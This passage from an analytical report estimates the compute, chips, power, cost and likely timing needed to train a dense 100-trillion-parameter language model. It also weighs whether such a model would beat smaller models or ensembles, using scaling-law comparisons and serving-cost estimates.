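They measured how long an A100 GPU takes for a matrix multiplication. Below a certain matrix size, the time stayed at about 4.5 microseconds. Sending data between chips also takes microseconds, so they assume at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. This minimum makes no difference at present, because the multiplications in current training runs take around 1 to 10 milliseconds. It starts to matter when a developer uses so many chips that each has only a tiny piece of work.

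With 800 layers, the minimum is 4 × 800 × 9 microseconds, or 29 milliseconds per step. Training on the 2 quadrillion tokens in case E would take at least this long:

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Minimum with 800 layers | Minimum with 134 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 500 million | 167 days | 28 days |
| 16 million | 125 million | 42 days | 7 days |
| 90 million | 22 million | 7 days | 1 day |

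GPT-3's proportions would therefore be a poor choice with small batches. With larger batches, a three-month run leaves plenty of time even for 800 layers.

### Limits on the size of a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation that searches for the fastest way to split a training run across a cluster. They assume 20 tokens per parameter and three months of training. For dense models on H100s, utilisation starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips can't move data fast enough. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the minimum time per step makes a three-month run impossible with any number of chips.

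At first sight, case E, with 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 60 times above the lower threshold and well below the upper one. But the lower threshold is for a model with about 13 trillion parameters, since that is the size for which 20 tokens per parameter take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A larger model has larger matrices, which more chips can share efficiently. In their formula, the largest efficient run of a given duration is proportional to

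parameters × batch size / layers

For 100 trillion parameters, with their typical values of 100 layers and 4 million tokens per batch, the threshold rises to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Case C, which uses about as much text as recent open models, is comfortably below the threshold. Case D is slightly above it, and case E exceeds it by a factor of eight. With 800 layers and the same batch size, the threshold drops back to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and case C is only just below it.

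Training above the threshold is possible but less efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A run at eight times the threshold would then need 16 to 23 times as many chips as a run at the threshold, with a third to half the utilisation.

The upper limit depends on the model's shape in the same way. The largest model that could finish training in three months has about 440 trillion parameters with 100 layers, but only 55 trillion with 800 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens.

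Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that these thresholds could be off by a factor of 10 to 100, mainly because nobody knows how batch size and depth should change as models grow. If the critical batch size grows as quickly as the DeepSeek researchers found, the threshold where utilisation starts to fall rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far more than this model would need. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that "rather optimistic".

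Better hardware would help less than this unless several parts improved together. In the simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raised the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Making the links between all GPUs as fast as those within a server raised it to 4 × 10²⁹, and both changes together raised it to 5 × 10³¹. The simulated H100s had fast links only within groups of eight, while a GB200 rack links 72 GPUs, so the threshold is probably higher for hardware sold in 2026.

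### Hardware failures

The simulations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that no chip ever fails, though in practice some fail every day. The Llama 3 Herd of Models reports 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, over 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. About 78 percent had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, most often a faulty GPU or its memory. Because all the GPUs work in step, a single failure can force the whole run to restart.

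A million accelerators would be 61 times as many. At the same failure rate per accelerator, training would be interrupted about every three minutes, or every four minutes counting only hardware problems, which are the most likely to grow with the number of chips.

Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. If that share also holds for the 54 days, the 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, stopped useful training for an average of at most 17 minutes each. A million accelerators with the same recovery time would make no progress, because the next failure would come before training resumed. To lose no more than 10 percent of the time, the developer would have to recover within about 18 seconds.

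A more promising approach is to keep a failure from stopping the whole cluster. In the design by Gherghescu and colleagues, each copy of the model uses 2,412 GPUs and would fail about once every 21 hours at Meta's failure rate. If the other 695 copies could keep training while one restarted, each failure would interrupt only a small part of the cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think failures among a million or more GPUs would be difficult but "likely manageable".

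Some faults are harder to notice. One slow GPU can hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. At the same rate, a million accelerators would have about seven such cases a day, plus any that nobody detected.

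## How many chips, how much power and money, and by what year?

Training the model on about as much text as recent open models used (case C) would take 1.1 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs six months and cost between $10 billion and $25 billion. The largest data centre of late 2026 could do this in about the same time with 8-bit arithmetic. Training on 20 tokens per parameter (case E) takes 67 times as much computation, more than all the AI chips in the world could perform in six months. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, one will match case C around the end of 2027 and case E in 2030 or early 2031. The date for case E is doubtful, because meeting it would probably require the world to spend several trillion dollars a year on AI hardware.

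### From FLOP to chips and dollars

The number of accelerators follows from

accelerators = training compute / (useful FLOP/s per accelerator × seconds of training)

If each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and the run lasts six months, or 15.8 million seconds, each one performs 1.58 × 10²² FLOP. Case C needs 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so it would require 1.14 million accelerators. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 2.3 gigawatts. The run would use 5 billion accelerator-hours, which would cost $10 billion at $2 per hour.

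The assumed speed is realistic for a GB200. Based on figures for a whole rack from Gherghescu and colleagues, one GB200 peaks at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. If the speed halves each time the numbers double in length, the peak would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, close to what Meta achieved, the GB200 would run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Two kilowatts per GB200 is too low once cooling is included. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A GB200 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of xAI (now part of SpaceX), to have 1.824 million H100-equivalents when complete, with 1,531 megawatts for the computing hardware and a total cost of $58 billion. That is 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 2.1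 per GB200. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 40 percent at peak, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), for a total of up to 2.9 kilowatts. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which gives a similar 2.8 kilowatts for the equivalent of one GB200.

Prices vary more. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $5.45 per hour for the newest generation of GPUs in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier, although the mix of listings changed in between. Tunguz (2026) reports that the hourly price of the B200, a close relative of the GB200, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in April.

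Owners pay less than renters. Spread over five years of continuous use, the cost of Colossus 2 is about $1.80 per hour for a GB200's share of the computing power, excluding electricity, staff and interest. Two dollars per hour is therefore roughly an owner's cost, and five dollars is what someone would pay to rent at short notice.

| Case | Accelerators | Power at 2 kW each | Power at 2.9 kW each | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $5 per hour |
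|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11,400 | 23 MW | 33 MW | $100 million | $250 million |
| B | 120,000 | 0.24 GW | 0.35 GW | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| C | 1.14 million | 2.3 GW | 3.3 GW | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| D | 11.4 million | 23 GW | 33 GW | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| E | 76 million | 152 GW | 220 GW | $670 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Even the 11,400 accelerators in case A have enough memory between them to hold the model during training, though not by much.

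These costs cover only the final training run. Developers spend much more on experiments, generating synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the final runs of released models at about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its rival MiniMax. At those shares, a developer that spent $10 billion on case C would spend $44 billion to $104 billion on research compute in total. A company that put all its resources into one enormous model could probably spend less on experiments relative to training.

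### Lower precision, newer chips and longer runs

The estimates for cases C and E change a good deal with the assumptions. The table starts from 2.9 kilowatts and $5 per hour.

| Assumption | Power, case C | Cost, case C | Power, case E | Cost, case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 GW | $25 billion | 220 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7 GW | $13 billion | 110 GW | $830 billion |
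| Twelve-month run | 1.7 GW | $25 billion | 110 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 25 percent utilisation | 5.3 GW | $40 billion | 350 GW | $2.7 trillion |
| Four more years of chip progress | 1.2 GW | $5 billion | 82 GW | $340 billion |
| 8-bit, twelve months and four years of progress | 0.3 GW | $2.5 billion | 21 GW | $170 billion |

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of the same chips, so it halves the power and cost. In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI expects developers to make this switch by 2030.

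A longer run needs fewer chips but the same number of chip-hours, so it draws less power and the chips cost the same to rent. Training runs of notable models have lengthened by about 20 percent a year since 2010. Epoch AI doubts that they will exceed a year, because a developer that trains for that long misses out on better methods that appear in the meantime.

Utilisation could easily be lower than 40 percent. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training in its cost estimates. In Case E, the chips would also spend much of their time exchanging data, which could double or triple the number of chips needed.

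Chip progress would help most, if it continues. Performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and performance per watt rose by about 28 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. Four years at these rates would cut the cost by 80 percent and the power by 63 percent. Plans for new sites suggest that power may fall faster. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 and use about 1,632 megawatts. That is 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, around half the figure for Colossus 2. The gains in cost are less certain, because renters paid more for the newest chips in 2026.

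### Data centres and spending in late 2026

With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, an H100-equivalent performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. If a developer could use an entire data centre for one run, training would take this long:

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.7 months | 4.8 years | 32 years |
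| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.3 months | 1.9 years | 13 years |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 13 days | 4.3 months | 2.4 years |

Colossus 2 has the most computing power of any known data centre, but Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built, has the most electrical capacity for computing hardware, at about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That is slightly less than the 2.4 gigawatts that the hardware in case C would draw with 16-bit arithmetic, before cooling. Case C is therefore about the right size for a single site, but because only about 80 percent of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, they are too imprecise to tell whether it would fit at a particular one.

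No site comes close to the 220 gigawatts that case E requires, which is almost half of the United States' average generation in 2023 (477 gigawatts). At the start of 2026, all the AI chips in the world required a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts that demand from data centres will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, with a total investment of nearly $7 trillion, as cited by The Information.

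The comparison with spending looks much the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. At the price of Colossus 2, the machines for a six-month run would cost:

- $45 billion to $91 billion in case C
- $450 billion to $910 billion in case D
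- $3 trillion to $6 trillion in case E

The lower figure in each range is for 8-bit arithmetic. The owner could use the machines for several more years after the run, but someone has to pay for them beforehand.

The leading developers could afford case C. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice the rental cost of case C at the higher price. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But either company would have to divert a large share of its chips from its customers and researchers for half a year.

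### Dates from the growth of training runs

If the largest run grows by a constant factor every year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, then

years after July 2025 = log(target / 5 × 10²⁶) / log(yearly growth factor)

Case C is 36 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If training runs grow fivefold each year, they will reach that size log 36 / log 5 = 2.2 years after Grok 4's.

| Case | 5 times a year | 4 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
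|---|---|---|---|
| B | May 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| C | October 2027 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| D | March 2029 | October 2029 | December 2031 |
| E | May 2030 | February 2031 | January 2034 |

These are the dates when the largest training run of any kind would use that much compute, whether or not anyone trains a dense model with 100 trillion parameters.

Another projection agrees with the date for case C. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which launched the institute's data-centre database, estimated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held, close to the 2.9 million that case C needs with 16-bit arithmetic.

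The starting point is a weakness of this projection, however. At four- or fivefold growth, some developer should have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by January 2026, but in September Epoch AI still knew of no run larger than Grok 4's. If the record did not grow until October 2026 and then resumed its old growth rate, every date in the two faster columns would be 15 months later. Case C would then arrive in the first half of 2029 and case E between August 2031 and May 2032.

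### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

A trend can continue only as long as power plants and factories keep up with it. The 2024 study by Epoch AI assumed that runs last two to nine months and estimated how large a run each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
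| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between training steps | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade, with power as the tightest limit. Case D is slightly below that level, and Case E is six times that level but still within the ranges for chips and for power across many sites.

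The estimate for power across many sites starts with the capacity of all US data centres in 2024, about 40 gigawatts. If that grows 15 percent a year, it will reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 used for purposes other than AI. The largest company might have a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80 percent of its share, about 8 gigawatts, to one run. After allowing for better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs, the study estimates that a run with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts. By the same reasoning, Case E would need about 36 gigawatts.

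Developers have added power faster than this calculation assumed. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts that year and devoted 80 percent to one training run, it would have 9.6 gigawatts for the run three years before the study expected anyone to have 8. That would make case D plausible before 2030, but it is only about a quarter of the power case E would need.

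Computing power at single sites may grow more slowly than it has. The record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. From Colossus 2 in late 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028, the record would double only about every 11 months. A company could still unexpectedly open a larger site, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those that will operate in early 2028 are already under construction. To keep training runs growing at the old rate, developers will probably have to connect several sites.

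### Chip supply and money

The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Training runs have grown much faster, but the largest can outgrow the supply of chips only for a while, by lasting longer or using a bigger share of it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power behind leading runs grew 2.4-fold a year, and that longer training accounted for much of the rest of their growth. If developers stop extending their runs, the growth of training runs could fall to around the rate in the last column of the table of dates.

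The leading companies also have room to take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 percent of those in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

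Even if chip sales grew at the slower rate, there would eventually be enough chips for case E. The world's stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13 million were new that year. If sales then grew 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach about 865 million by the end of 2029. Case E needs 95 million with 8-bit arithmetic, or 11 percent of that stock. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about the same share of the world's AI compute for all purposes.

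Performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so spending on chips must grow by 68 percent a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold annually. The large cloud companies have recently increased their capital spending at almost exactly that pace. If they continued for three more years, their spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $4.7 trillion in 2029. For computing power to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy as a whole.

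Investors have so far been willing to provide large sums. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that outside lenders then committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

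Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for case C. The deals come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so a case C run needs perhaps two or three times as much borrowing as Anthropic has already arranged. The deals are weak evidence about case E. The five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital projects than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further growth increasingly depends on lenders.

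### Other reasons for slower or faster growth

Serving users competes with training for the same chips. AI's power use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Such a company loses revenue whenever it gives more chips to training. Better software and hardware ease the conflict somewhat. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

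Reinforcement learning also slows the growth of training compute. In this part of training, the model writes many attempts at a task and the developer rewards the good ones. Chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in ordinary training, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of at most 20 percent. As developers shift their budgets towards reinforcement learning, the same money buys fewer FLOP, so training compute could fall behind its trend even if spending does not.

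Growth could also speed up. A developer that now uses 10 percent of its research compute for final runs could raise that share to 40 percent. This would be a one-time fourfold increase in compute for final runs, equal to about a year of growth, and would require no new chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the automation of research as another possible cause of faster growth, and tight regulation or a loss of investor confidence as possible causes of a slowdown.

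For case E, money seems the most likely reason for delay. If chips keep improving at the current rate, the machines for a six-month run with 8-bit arithmetic would cost about $750 billion in May 2030, the earliest date in the table. That is three quarters of what the world spent on AI infrastructure in 2026. By January 2034, the date for 2.5-fold growth, they would cost about $170 billion, which a large company might be able to raise even if the world's spending had not grown.

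## Would such a model be worth training and running?

A model with 100 trillion parameters would probably not be worth training and running if it were trained on the amount of text that recent open models used (case C). For the same training compute, a model a tenth of the size could train on ten times as much text. It should predict text slightly better and cost about a tenth as much to run. The case for 100 trillion parameters improves once a developer has run out of text and still has compute to spare. Even then, experiments on small models suggest that several smaller models would be a better use of the spare compute.

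### A smaller model for the same compute

Training 10 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, exactly as much as 100 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments gives a way to compare the two:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, E is the loss of a perfect model, and the other terms are the penalties for limited size and limited text. There are two sets of constants, the original ones and those that *Chinchilla Scaling* obtained by refitting the formula:

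| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, the size penalty for 100 trillion parameters is 482.01 / (10¹⁴)^0.3478, or 0.0065. The other terms follow in the same way:

| | 100 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 10 trillion parameters, 300 trillion tokens |
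|---|---|---|
| Original: size penalty | 0.0072 | 0.0158 |
| Original: text penalty | 0.0594 | 0.0308 |
| Original: loss | 1.7601 | 1.7401 |
| Corrected: size penalty | 0.0065 | 0.0145 |
| Corrected: text penalty | 0.0245 | 0.0106 |
| Corrected: loss | 1.8482 | 1.8423 |

The smaller model has a slightly lower loss with both sets of constants, by 0.020 and 0.006. A loss of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is e^−L. With the corrected constants, this would be 15.85 percent for the smaller model and 15.75 percent for the larger one.

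Ten trillion parameters is close to the best size for this much compute. With the corrected constants, the optimum is 14.6 trillion parameters and 206 trillion tokens, where the loss is only 0.0002 lower than at ten trillion parameters. With the original constants, the optimum is 4.5 trillion parameters, but a model of that size would need 660 trillion tokens, more than twice the central estimate of usable public text.

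The 10-trillion-parameter model would already need about three passes through all of that text. Repeated text improves a model slightly less than new text does, so the repetition would add about 5 percent to the compute, too little to change the result.

A developer with only 30 trillion tokens would also have a better option than a model with 100 trillion parameters. It could train a model with 25 trillion parameters on the same text four times, again for 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much text. The loss would then be 1.7459 with the original constants and 1.8429 with the corrected ones, nearly as low as for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens.

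### What size alone adds

Suppose compute is no obstacle and the developer only decides how large a model to train once on 30 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.7874 | 1.8740 |
| 10 trillion | 1.7686 | 1.8562 |
| 100 trillion | 1.7601 | 1.8482 |
| unlimited | 1.7528 | 1.8417 |

Going from 10 to 100 trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.008 or 0.009 and takes ten times the compute. Spending the same compute on ten times as much text would lower it by 0.014 or 0.029.

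For comparison, Chinchilla's loss under the formula is 0.026 to 0.046 lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam questions. Enlarging a model from 10 to 100 trillion parameters would reduce loss by a fifth to a third as much.

No model's loss can fall below E, so it may be fairer to measure the gain as a share of the avoidable loss. The tenfold increase in size removes 11 percent of it with the original constants and 20 percent with the corrected ones. Nobody knows how a gain this close to E would affect a model's abilities.

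### How far the formula can be trusted

Both models in the comparison are far outside the range of Hoffmann's experiments, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Even the smaller model has about 600 times as many parameters as the largest one tested, and even the larger model would train on 60 times the most text used in any experiment. Training either one would take 6 million times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets that Hoffmann's team tested.

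The formula's predictions become less accurate even over much shorter extrapolations. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the training runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute and used it to predict those that used more. The formula described the whole dataset well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions got worse when the largest test runs took 50 times as much compute as the largest runs used for fitting.

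The comparison is also sensitive to the exponents. The corrected β has a standard error of about 0.02, and raising β by that amount while keeping the other constants fixed would make the two models practically equal. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a new fit with a higher β would also have a different B.

The formula is at its weakest for lopsided combinations such as 100 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The few models in Hoffmann's experiments with so little text per parameter already fitted it badly. *Skaling* traces errors of this kind to the assumption that size and text act independently. In its experiments, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Its replacement formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

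L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

Fits of this formula to two collections of training runs both favour the 10-trillion-parameter model, but they differ on how the best number of tokens per parameter changes as compute grows. In one fit it falls, which would eventually favour very large models, and in the other it rises.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) warns that at large enough budgets, the irreducible loss E dominates and all ways of dividing the compute become about equally good. This may already be true here, since E makes up more than 98 percent of both models' loss with the corrected constants. If so, the formula helps little in choosing between them, and the choice depends on running costs and on abilities that the average loss over all tokens doesn't reflect.

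### Room for facts

The clearest advantage of a large model is that it can store more facts. In experiments with made-up biographies, transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At these rates, 100 trillion parameters could hold 200 to 360 trillion bits, or 25 to 45 terabytes.

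This may be more than the training text contains. At a loss of 1.85, each token adds about 2.7 bits of information that the model could not predict, so 30 trillion tokens contain about 80 trillion bits. Between 22 and 40 trillion parameters would be enough to memorize all of it, so a model with 100 trillion parameters would need much more text than in case C to use its capacity. By contrast, a model with 10 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens has room for less than 5 percent of the unpredictable information in its text.

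Spare capacity may even do harm. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized their training data until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize. A model that never reaches capacity might memorize what a smaller one would have to generalize from, though the risk is lower if it trains on each text only once.

The capacity figures may be too low. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies trained their models too little, and tried too few training settings, to reach full capacity on larger datasets. If so, smaller models could also hold more than estimated.

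Much of what a very large model could store would be obscure. Li's knowledge probes show recall rising with the logarithm of size. Li also cites an estimate that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorize every fact in Wikidata if it saw each one 100 times in training. Each further tenfold increase in size would therefore mostly add facts that few people ask about. Li cites evidence that looking up such facts works where a model's memory fails, and a search costs far less than a hundredfold larger model. Memory is still better when a task depends on a connection that the model would not have searched for.

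### Rare skills

Larger models also learn more from rare examples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers mixed extra tasks into the training text at different frequencies. Small models also learned the common tasks, but needed more examples to do so. On tasks that appeared only once per batch, small models stopped improving early, while larger models kept improving. The larger models did better on these rare tasks even than smaller models with the same overall loss or the same training compute.

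*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) similarly reports that models of different sizes learned common facts roughly equally well, but larger models learned rare facts from fewer examples.

This is a good reason not to judge the two models by average loss alone. The 100-trillion-parameter model could have a slightly higher loss and still be better at uncommon tasks. But the other model would train on ten times as much text, so its training data would contain about ten times as many examples of each rare task. Neither study shows which advantage is greater at this scale.

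### When text runs out but compute does not

If text is limited to 300 trillion tokens, the corrected constants imply that a developer should increase both model size and text up to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little over twice the compute in case C. The best model for that much compute has 22 trillion parameters and uses all the text. Any compute beyond that has to go into something other than new text, such as more parameters or repetition. A model with 100 trillion parameters trained on all the text (case D) would take 4.6 times as much compute as the 22-trillion-parameter model and lower the loss by another 0.005.

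Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this situation on a small scale, training every model on the same 200 million tokens and allowing unlimited compute. With ordinary training, increasing model size soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of the training text.

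They could prevent this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size:

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. The largest model had seven parameters per token, twice as many as in case C, so a model can benefit from having more parameters than training tokens. But the same formula puts that model within 0.04 of the loss that an infinitely large one would reach.

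Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the limit of 3.43 for a single model. With the best settings, the loss approached 3.27 as the number of such models grew. Kim and colleagues conclude that, for large enough models, training two with 300 million parameters each is better than training one with 600 million. If the same proportions held for 30 trillion tokens, two models with 45 trillion parameters each would beat one with 90 trillion, though this extrapolates from a dataset 150,000 times smaller. Training the two separately would also greatly reduce the communication between chips.

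A newer study supports the result with even less text. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 398 million parameters on subsets of web text. They found that a larger model overfits sooner when trained repeatedly on the same text, whereas adding models to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe without ensembles reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more compute. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

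Scarce text is therefore a reason to use more parameters in total, but not necessarily to put them all in one dense model. An ensemble takes as much compute to run as a single model with the same total number of parameters, unless the developer distils it into a smaller model.

### What it would cost to run

A dense model with 100 trillion parameters performs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each token it reads or writes. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 100 terabytes and fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The chips must read all the weights each time they generate a token.

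An H100 can read its memory at about 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 41 tokens per second, before any delay from communication between chips. More chips would shorten the reading time, but they would spend more of their time exchanging results.

The cost per token falls sharply when many people use the model at once. At $3 per chip per hour, 1,250 H100s cost $3,750 an hour. If they served one person at 41 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost about $25,000. If several hundred people shared each pass through the weights, the minimum cost would depend on how fast the chips can do the arithmetic. At 20 percent utilisation, the most that Epoch AI assumes for generating text, a million tokens would take 139 H100-hours and cost about $420.

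In December 2024, Erdil estimated a much higher cost of about $3,000 per million output tokens for serving his scaled-up GPT-4, which is 50 times the size of the original and writes 10 to 20 tokens per second. That cost is also 50 times the $60 that OpenAI charged for the original. The $420 estimate assumes there are always enough users, and leaves out profit and the extra work of handling long texts. A real service would cost more than $420, but the gap is wide enough that $3,000 could be too high for a popular model.

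However, Erdil's estimate is for a mixture of experts, which he assumed GPT-4 to be. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would cost more to run. When serving many users, the chips would read about the same amount of data for either model, because different tokens use different experts, but they would do more arithmetic for the dense model. If the mixture used a quarter of its parameters for each token, a dense model would need four times as much arithmetic and could cost up to four times as much.

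Heavy use would also soon require an amount of compute comparable to training. Generating 50 trillion tokens a year, OpenAI's reported output in early 2024, would take 10²⁸ FLOP a year with this model, more than half the training compute in case C. At Erdil's price, customers would have to pay $150 billion a year for those tokens.

### Could smaller models win by thinking longer?

Erdil expects models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters to beat a 100-trillion-parameter model by using more compute for each answer. For the price of one token from the large model, a customer could get roughly 10 tokens from a dense model with 10 trillion parameters or 100 from one with 1 trillion. The smaller models could use the extra tokens to reason at length or make several attempts.

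He also thinks that a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person, even without long reasoning. At $3,000 per million tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second, it would cost $108 to $216 an hour, which is in the range of a professional's pay. But the model would write 27,000 to 54,000 words an hour, so the comparison with a person is fair only if most of those words are reasoning that the customer never sees.

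Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, had reached the same range of sizes from training costs. He estimated that a dense model with a trillion parameters, trained on Nvidia's A100 chips with the amount of text that Hoffmann's results call for, would cost about $300 million. Ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion, because the text has to grow along with the model. He put the practical limit for the hardware of the time between these two sizes. Chips have improved a great deal since, so his limit no longer applies. Erdil's argument would still hold if chips became cheaper, because it concerns the relative cost of large and small models.

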